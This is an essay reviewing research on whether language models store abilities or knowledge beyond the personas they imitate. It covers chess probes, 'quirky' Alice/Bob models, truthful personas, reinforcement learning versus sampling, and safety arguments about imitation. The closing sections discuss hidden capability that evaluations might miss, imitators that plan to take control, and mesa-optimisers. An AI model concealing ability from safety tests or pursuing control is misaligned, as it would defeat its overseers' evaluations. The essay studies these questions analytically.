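Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes to test whether a network that sees only the written moves of chess games keeps track of the board. He trained networks with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from Lichess. Probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in new games, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Because even the random network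 scored that high, a high score alone is weak evidence that a network tracks the board.

Even a large difference doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The outer wall of an oven gets warm while a cake bakes, so you can tell by touching it that the oven is on, but the wall's warmth doesn't bake the cake. A probe may similarly pick up a by-product of the calculation, or combine information that the network never combines. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth* that a probe can often succeed too easily when the task is simple and there are many activations to read.

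They prefer the logit lens, which takes the network's final step of turning activations into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. This doesn't require training a new formula, so any answer that appears is already in a form the network can turn into output.

Activation steering gives more direct evidence because it changes the activations while the network is running:

x′ = x + αv

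Here x is the list of activations, v is a list of numbers that represents some property, and α sets the strength of the change. Karvonen subtracted the numbers that represented one piece, such as a pawn, without changing the written moves. For the larger network, the share of next moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves.

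### A chess network's estimate of skill

Strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating a player's skill should help a network predict the next move. A probe on Karvonen's larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

To steer the network, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. He then added or subtracted this difference while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives the larger network's win rates as percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

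| Starting position | No steering | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The persona changes how well this network plays, not just its style. The random openings seem to have made the network play like a weak player, since the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Raising the network's estimate of player skill recovered much of the ability that the openings had hidden.

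This partly meets the earlier requirement that removing a constraint should help on many tasks. Karvonen took his skill numbers from turns 25 to 35 of ordinary games, and they also worked at other stages and in strange positions. But he reports the best result from several settings, and the gain from a normal start was under 3 percentage points. He suggests there was little room for improvement because the average player in the training games had a rating of 1690, which was already above the network's level. The change improved the moves, but nothing suggests they became better than the human players' moves. The result also fits the latent-space account, which describes moving a skill coordinate from weak to strong.

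The random openings count against van Merwijk's suggestion that a model's full ability would appear in unfamiliar contexts. Hardly any real game begins with 20 random moves, yet the network played worse after such openings. It seems to have used the random moves as evidence about who was playing.

It is unclear whether the network finds strong moves while it imitates a weak player. The skill estimate was easiest to read at the last layer, and the board at a somewhat earlier one. Karvonen therefore suggests that the network first works out a range of possible moves, then uses the skill estimate to select one. If so, that range would include the better move even when the network plays a weaker one, but he didn't look for it.

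### Two characters who answer differently

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for the right answer inside models that were giving a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions, where each question had two possible answers. If the prompt named Alice, the training examples gave the correct answer. If it named Bob, they followed a false rule. For example, Bob thinks the largest city in a region is its capital. When adding, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he takes 23 + 28 to be 61.

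The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts to predict which statements she would call true. In these prompts, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could be detecting either one. The researchers then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the output differs from the truth. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions mostly matched the truth even when the model gave Bob's wrong answer. In later layers, they sometimes matched the output instead.

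To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They expressed each result as a share of the gap between two other probes:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in his prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

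Some of this success is unsurprising, because a model applying Bob's rule for addition has to work out the true sum before raising its first digit. Cases where Bob's rule doesn't depend on the truth are more informative. To judge whether a product review is favourable, for instance, he only checks whether it contains any positive words. The best type of probe still recovered 92% of the gap on such questions in the harder test.

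The same probe can therefore recover the truth for both characters, as one would expect if they shared a reasoner. But probes trained on Bob's wrong answers could also recover those answers when the prompt named Alice. This suggests that these models represent both answers at once, contrary to the "Chameleon" hypothesis that Mallen and colleagues had considered before the experiments. Under that hypothesis, which closely resembles van Merwijk's, only the truth or the view of some typical persona is present in every context, and the model modifies it to produce the output.

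They also tested whether the models use the information the probes detect, by flipping the activations to the other side of each probe's dividing line. A probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements recovered slightly less of the gap than logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights (76% against 81%). But flipping activations along its direction changed the models' answers much more, so the probe that best recovers an answer need not match what the model relies on. Flipping also had fairly small effects in the middle layers, where probes generalised best.

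The experimenters created the two characters in these models by fine-tuning. Mallen and colleagues note that this probably overwrote some of the mechanisms the models already had, and that the models didn't have to fit many other sets of answers into the same space as these two. They think it implausible that, in most contexts, a base model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both by using only the model's inputs and outputs and by examining its activations, partly with the logit lens. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model has stored. None of these methods can show that ordinary training on human text also leads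 models to store answers they don't state.

### Truth as a trait of certain authors

A model might separate true from false statements without working out what is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that truthful authors tend to resemble one another, for instance by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model could learn to recognise this truthful persona and predict that authors who fit it will also be right about other subjects.

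The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early assistant model, on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On questions left out of the training, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The facts in the training answers shouldn't explain this rise, since learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, shouldn't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the automatic score to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training on four-fifths.

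A small amount of training therefore improved answers on many subjects, as expected if it removed a general constraint. But Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the truthful share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The training may also have moved the model towards better-informed authors, which would not make it better than those authors. Joshi and colleagues expect no improvement in contexts where the training text contains no truthful statements, whereas an idealised reasoner should sometimes find the right answer even there.

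To study how such a persona forms, they trained small networks on equations written by invented agents. Each of the four operators had two meanings, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 gives 5 if it means addition and 1 if it means subtraction. In one version of the text, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other version, each of these three agents used the true meanings of only two operators. Both versions also included four agents who used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the network predicted for them on the fourth.

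In the version with consistently truthful agents, the network predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operators would also be truthful about the fourth. In the other version, it predicted that an agent with the same record would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar agent in the training text was wrong about it. Reasoning could not have revealed which meaning was true, so "truth" here meant only what one group agreed on.

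Joshi and colleagues then trained probes to read an equation's answer just before a network produced it, and tested them on the fourth operator. These figures come from the version with a truthful persona.

| Imitated agent | True answer readable | False answer readable |
|---|---|---|
| Least truthful | 93% | 96% |
| Most truthful | 100% | 79% |

Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right only 24% to 48% of the time. The network therefore seems to calculate both answers for every agent and then select one. If so, it uses the same calculations for all the agents, and further training would only have to change which answer it selects. But it produces the false answer by a second procedure, with the same standing as the first, rather than by adding something to the true answer. The researchers didn't steer this network, so it isn't certain that it uses both answers. They also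 made true and false answers equally easy to calculate and labelled each equation with its author's name, and real text is rarely labelled so neatly.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues induced errors through prompts rather than fine-tuning. They gave models up to 40 wrongly labelled examples, such as favourable reviews marked "negative" and unfavourable ones marked "positive", and then a new case to label. The models tended to repeat the mistake. Across 14 classification tasks, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correctly labelled examples and 37.4% with wrongly labelled ones.

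In GPT-J's early layers, the provisional answers read with the logit lens were about equally accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. Around layer 14, accuracy began to fall with wrong examples and kept rising with right ones. The researchers then switched off the later layers of three models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, later layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, later layers off |
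|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the sampling error. In that model, much of the harm from wrong examples came from attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads, about 1% of the total, that focused on the labels of earlier examples from the same category as the new case. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between prompts with correct and wrong examples.

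This experiment comes closer than the others described so far to finding and removing a constraint. A better answer appears first, in a form the network could output, and later components override it. The researchers found the five heads with a toy task about plants, sports and animals, but removing the heads also helped on the 14 real tasks. The early answers depended on what the labels meant. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance.

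However, the five heads copy labels from the examples in the prompt, so they don't store the errors of any group of people. Following the examples provided is often useful. Turning off GPT-J's later layers did make its answers more accurate, but only on tasks such as telling praise from criticism, which most people can do. Even then, it remained far less accurate than it was with correct examples.

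### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

A model can also fail to give an answer it has stored when nobody has asked it to play a character. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. They then measured how well different scores ranked the answers:

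K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

External scores used only the models' token probabilities, including the probability of replying "True" when asked whether an answer was right. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations and gave a higher K for every model and type of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 and 14% for Meta's Llama 3.

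One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. For 9% of all the questions, as with this one, the model never produced the correct answer but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

These results show that models can store facts that don't appear even in 1,000 samples. But they weaken the link between hidden knowledge and constraints. The BMW answer probably comes from confusing two things called B58, and a model could give it even if no group of authors believed it. If models often fail to produce facts for such reasons, finding that a model holds the right answer while giving a wrong one in character is not enough to show that the character caused the error.

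The probe's task was also easier than the model's, because it only had to identify the right answer, not generate it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The facts came from a public database, so even perfect recall would not go beyond what people had already written down.

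### Style, values and ability

Much of the research on personas inside models concerns character traits. Marks and colleagues describe experiments that found internal features active on text by sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. Adding one of these features to an assistant's activations made the assistant behave the same way. Features found in base models also usually work in their post-trained versions. Marks and colleagues say that training or examples in the prompt often change the assistant's character by acting on these shared representations.

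These findings support the idea that one set of components describes many personas. They don't show that the personas share a way of reasoning, because a network could represent sarcasm the same way for every persona and still use different methods of arithmetic for a statistician and a beginner.

Changing a model's persona can also change which facts it states. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. They explain that someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The model presumably still stored the modern number, but its answer doesn't show whether it retrieved 50 before writing 38.

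The evidence on reasoning ability is more limited. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. The panic may have harmed its reasoning, but a difficult position in the game could have caused both. Karvonen's experiment is more convincing because he changed the skill estimate himself and saw the win rate change. The next section covers whether prompting a large language model with an expert persona makes it more capable.

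### Many small rules for arithmetic

Simple arithmetic should be one of the easiest places to find a general reasoner, because short methods exist and people rarely disagree about the answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in four base models of up to 70 billion parameters. They didn't fine-tune the models, so whatever they found came from ordinary training.

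To find which components mattered for a problem such as 226 − 68, the researchers replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. When they set all other components to their average values, the ones that mattered still accounted for 96% of the performance of Llama 3 8B, the model they studied in most detail. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

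Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following simple rules, and call the result a "bag of heuristics". One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 160. Then 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, is the only number that all three make more likely. These rules already accounted for most of a model's accuracy early in training and developed gradually from there, so no general method seems to have replaced them.

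For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation. This fits poorly with the idea of a single reasoner that applies general methods everywhere, but is consistent with the earlier argument that a network with a fixed number of layers may have to use quick approximations. The small networks that Doshi and colleagues trained to add numbers learned a more regular method, but they had no other task to learn.

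The experiment covers a narrow kind of arithmetic, in which the numbers went up to about 1,000 and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers also identified the important components using only problems the models solved, although they separately investigated when and why the rules fail.

Different characters could still share one bag of heuristics. The prompts named no authors, so we don't know whether a model uses the same rules when it imitates a mathematician as when it imitates a child. If it does, disabling a rule should make both characters worse at the same sums. Their arithmetic ability would then have a common source, but one that is reliable only on problems its rules cover.

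## How much can prompting, sampling and further training draw out?

Even if a network stores more ability than it usually shows, people might not be able to draw it out. Under van Merwijk's original post, the commenter thought that all prompts and kinds of training together would probably reach that ability. Van Merwijk replied only that perhaps no single prompt reaches all of it, so both could be right. The commenter also thought that researchers would have to measure how capable such a model would be without its limits, because argument alone couldn't settle it.

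In an informal experiment that fits van Merwijk's reply, a LessWrong user asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% when the prompt included ten examples, and 76% when it looked like Python documentation and had no examples. The documentation gave no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 had an ability that the plain description often failed to bring out.

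This doesn't show that GPT-3 had a general sorting method that a constraint was holding back. Another user suspected that it had instead memorised many programming tutorials in compressed form. Blending examples from those tutorials would usually sort a short list, and would work best when the prompt looked like a tutorial. Testing longer lists, or lists of unfamiliar kinds of items, could help to separate the two explanations, because a general method should still work on them.

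### Asking for more than an author would write

Asking a language model for better-than-human text may not produce it, because an accurate predictor continues a prompt as its likely author would. Suppose a prompt begins "Here is a correct proof of" and names a famous unsolved conjecture. Most documents that begin this way contain a mistaken proof, so the best prediction is another mistaken proof, even if the network could do better.

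Cunningham's example of Venus suggests a way round this. If someone asks the model whether the records contain an undiscovered pattern, Cunningham expects it to reply, as a scientist would, that there is no known pattern. People could instead start records of many observations for the model to complete. Its predictions could follow an undiscovered cycle, which people could then find themselves.

The same method might work for roulette. If the prompt is a casino's log ending in six reds, a model that has learned from real logs should give black a probability of about 49%, whereas a model imitating gamblers will write that black is due. But no such record exists for the proof of an unproved theorem, and Cunningham's case is hypothetical.

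Putting brilliant text in the prompt creates a different problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that superhuman text suggests an AI wrote it. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that a document has an AI author, and a passage this good is 100,000 times more likely to come from an AI than from a person. Given the passage, the model should assign a probability of about 99% to an AI author. It would then predict what such an AI would write next. That prediction depends on how the training text describes AIs, and may be quite different from the network's own best answer.

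Describing a human expert avoids that problem but probably limits the model to what experts write. Karvonen's chess network is consistent with such a limit, since there was no sign that it played better than the people it had learned from, even when he raised its estimate of player skill. The "Professor Smith" prompt is weaker evidence about expert personas, because it also included examples of truthful answers, which may explain its success.

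Labelling each training document with its source would give users another way to ask for good text. They could put a reliable encyclopedia's label in the prompt, and the model would rely less on inferring who was writing. Because the label selects among sources, it would help much less with a question that every source gets wrong than with one that encyclopedias answer correctly.

### Counting successes over many attempts

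Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts rather than on predicting what an author would write. In the version most used for mathematics, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This often raises scores a lot. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches the model to reason better or makes it use an ability it already had.

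Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to answer this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to two invented problems.

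| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on the first attempt, but the base model can solve both problems and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. For programming and images, the starting models had already received some post-training. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

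Success within many attempts can include lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked numbers at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that could narrow each answer down to 50 plausible numbers, and guessed among them, would have a 2% chance per attempt and a pass@256 of 99%, like the base model in the table.

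Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems from 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six that the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. So the base models' rare successes seem mostly genuine, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

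This supports the claim that ordinary sampling hides much of what a base model can do. It fits less well with the idea that reinforcement learning simply removes a constraint from an excellent reasoner, because that reasoner should still solve the problems it could solve before. The narrowing looks more like selection of one style that usually works. A base model may write in several styles, sometimes like a strong mathematician and sometimes like a weak one.

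Training a model to imitate a stronger one can also add ability. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on written reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested. They conclude that it learned reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1 that the base model lacked. If the base model already contained an idealised reasoner, it's not obvious why it would need to learn these patterns from another model, though the examples might also have been an effective way to draw that reasoner out.

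### Sharpening whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely answers even likelier, a different sampling method might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling each whole answer x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is greater than 1. They call this the power distribution. Low temperature applies a similar formula one token at a time, which can have a very different effect.

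Suppose a model has three possible solutions to a problem. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of 40%. The other two begin with "Suppose" and have 30% each. The table compares the methods at α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

| Solution | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Let" | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Each that begins with "Suppose" | 30% | 42% | 19% |

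Low-temperature sampling favours "Suppose" because the two solutions that start with that word have a combined probability of 60%. It selects the word based on this total, regardless of how the probability is split between them. The power distribution weights each complete solution according to its own probability, so it favours the most likely one.

A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version, using a rule that favours text with a higher probability under the base model. It repeats this many times as the answer grows, generating nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

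Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, correctly answered 49.6% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised its score to 78.5%. Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from this training, and low temperature achieved 67%. On a set of programming problems, the base model with power sampling scored slightly higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, at 57.3% against 53.7%.

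Some of power sampling's larger advantages over reinforcement learning are less informative. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, power sampling scored 73.2% on programming, while reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison was with a model that training had made worse. Phi-3.5-mini had also already learned to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model in the strict sense.

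Since sharpening works, the base model must often give a correct solution a higher probability than any particular wrong one. But voting among the human authors of the training text could also produce this pattern, as in the chess networks that played better at low temperature.

A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), keeps the view that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates sampling on reasoning the base model already has. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling recovered much less of the gain from training. On MATH500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of that gain across three pairs of base and trained models. On the harder AIME problems, it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling.

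The two papers used different starting points, which explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured gains from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. If we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature score, power sampling's share of the training gain falls from 87% to 61%. That is still far above 27%, so differences between the models or the training must also matter. The sampling program also handled long answers poorly. On AIME problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the poor result there may partly reflect a bad approximation to the power distribution.

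### Borrowing a few words

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. At every step, both models read the same partial answer. If their most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

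The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of its gain on 120 AIME problems. The table gives the results of this and several simpler changes to the base model.

| Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
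| Borrow the trained model's tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem…", so the first word alone may steer the base model towards that sort of text. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" and letting it write the rest drew out 35% of the gain from training. The size of the effect is uncertain, because adding "I" halved the gain and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

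Most of the gain came from later words. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" in similar places made it much worse. In the successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, only 2.6% of the changes to the text involved such opening or pausing words, while about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

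The hypothesis could explain why borrowing so few tokens makes a difference. If the base model can already continue a good solution, it may need only occasional redirection. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much the trained model contributes. A chess master who chose one move in 25 for a beginner could win many games by stepping in at the right moments, and those wins would owe much to the master's skill. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the average length of the answers, so they affected the text well beyond the places where they appeared.

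The experiment also complicates the finding that training narrows what a model can solve. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful without the usual loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have produced.

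### Puzzles that the model never solved

Problems that a model always fails are a better test of whether training can teach something new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. It introduces a new programming language for the factories and new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's training text.

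A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed. This kind of training compares successful attempts with unsuccessful ones, so it cannot improve the model if every attempt fails.

The researchers got round this by first rewarding partly correct programs, so a program that handled six of ten test tapes correctly would earn 0.6. Progress soon stalled, with almost no programs passing every test. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

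Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach strategies that the original model couldn't carry out. They also cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that longer training extended a model's abilities on puzzles made of letters, where its base model did poorly. They think that whether training sharpens an old skill or produces a new one depends on the rewards, the training data and the difficulty of the task.

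Failing 128 times doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would solve a puzzle within 128 attempts only about 1% of the time. The starting model had already received instruction training, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a base model with a trained one. Still, if each step used the researchers' usual 768 attempts, the model made about 350,000 attempts during the 450 steps before its sudden improvement. Partial rewards also guided it towards the answer, so the process was closer to taking a whole course than to having a constraint removed.

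The researchers also tested how well learned skills transfer by having models write programs to simulate bouncing balls. Trained models could handle harder versions of familiar tasks and combine skills they had learned separately. They did poorly when a problem required a qualitatively different approach, such as recognising that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever. If training had removed the constraints on a general reasoner, the models should have found at least some of these approaches.

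### What a quick gain would show

The amount of training matters because the hypothesis predicts that a little training can draw out a lot of ability the model already has. If twenty corrected examples about roulette made a model much better at probability, the rival accounts, most of them from *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, could explain that too. The useful evidence is therefore how far the improvement spreads to other problems and how well the model ends up performing.

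If the model improved only on questions much like the twenty examples, local heuristics would be enough to explain the improvement. If it also improved on questions about insurance and genetics, but only to about the level of real statisticians, it might have moved from gamblers to statisticians in a latent space of author types. If it correctly answered questions that statisticians get wrong, that would favour an idealised reasoner over both of these explanations, but not over the meta-reasoner or the psychologist.

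A quick gain therefore rules out very little by itself. Starting the response with "Alright" helped without any training, but the base model still solved only 13% of the AIME problems on one attempt. People had already solved all of those problems, so moving towards the style of a more careful author would be enough to explain the gain. The Manufactoria model reached a much higher score, but needed long training on one kind of puzzle. Neither result shows that a little training can draw out ability beyond that of the best human authors.

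Results from the most capable systems have a different weakness as evidence, because they don't show whether an ability came from predicting text or from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was trained in both ways, was the only model in Sun and colleagues' 2025 tests to have more than trivial success on medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles. The same uncertainty applies to the much stronger mathematical results that frontier systems produced in 2026. A system that proves a new theorem may be using a reasoner its base model already contained, or methods it discovered while being rewarded for correct proofs.

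Comparing such a system with its base model would help, but developers usually keep base models private. Even with access, researchers would face the same problem as in the Manufactoria experiment. If the base model failed to find the proof in thousands of attempts, they could not tell whether it lacked the ability or had a chance of success too small to measure.

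## How far can imitation learning go, and does it keep a system at human level?

Some proposals for safe AI depend on imitation keeping a system close to human level. In one, researchers would put a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them messages, images and videos, and record what they type in response. They would train a network to predict the group's typing, then freeze it and run many copies, each much faster than a person. The hope is that enough fast copies could stop anyone from building a more dangerous kind of AI.

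Christiano's *Against mimicry* explains that imitation is appealing because a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and then does it, seems unable to carry out any elaborate scheme that the user wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter argue similarly about human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes towards good imitation.

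### Machines with uneven abilities

Christiano nevertheless thinks the copycat is seriously flawed, because machines can't match people equally well at every ability. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks.

The user wants the robot to stack slowly, but by many natural measures the best imitation of the person is to fail every time. A robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never matches. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is also lower for the robot that always fails. Measured from the robot to the person, it is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, for that robot and infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, because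 the person never does.

Christiano's concern goes beyond the failing robot, which a defender of imitation could call useless but not dangerous. If a system can't match people exactly, its behaviour depends on how it approximates them, and nobody can guarantee that it will do only what a person would do. Language models also recall far more facts than any person but can fail at a long deduction, so "human level" doesn't describe them well.

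Christiano also suggests that a system could imitate a person who has help from another AI. If that help makes the person better than anyone working alone, a perfect imitator will also exceed ordinary human ability.

### What a hidden reasoner would change

If the idealised-reasoner hypothesis is right, testing a model that imitates people would reveal only the ability of those people and miss the greater ability the model has learned. A developer could find that a model performs at human level and release it, and someone else could then make it much more capable with a small amount of further training. Safety tests would therefore have to include attempts to fine-tune the model as well as questions put to the original.

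Yudkowsky gives a different reason to expect an imitator to have spare ability. In a passage that a forum user called Eli quotes, he says that exact imitation is "a bigger ask than superior capability". His example is that building a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. But this argument is about exact imitation, and a model can be useful long before its imitation is exact.

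Hidden ability wouldn't by itself refute Cohen and Hutter, because their argument is about what an imitator does. They consider the objection that a system that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might plan to take control. They reply that a planner needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. Given these, it might plan to make computers by sending emails, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. An idealised reasoner could likewise work out answers for every persona without acting on any of them. This protection weakens once someone trains the system for a goal other than imitation.

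Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a competent imitator of human decisions should learn an approximation of the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter take the danger to be that the imitator might learn to plan optimally, because "do this optimally" is often simpler to state than "do this as a person would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model that plans like a person in most contexts but optimally in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". This reply also counts against van Merwijk's suggestion that the reasoner's full ability would appear in unfamiliar contexts, since a human limit that applies everywhere is simpler than one with exceptions.

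A network might learn powerful general planning before it learns people's limits, in which case it would for a time be more capable than the people it was imitating. But no general method came before the narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

### Does an optimiser produce the imitation?

In the comments under Christiano's post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed where a powerful imitator's ability would come from. Yudkowsky agreed that imitating human thoughts can produce powerful systems. He said that the result, in the limit, is a powerful mesa-optimiser that works out how to imitate people. A mesa-optimiser is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

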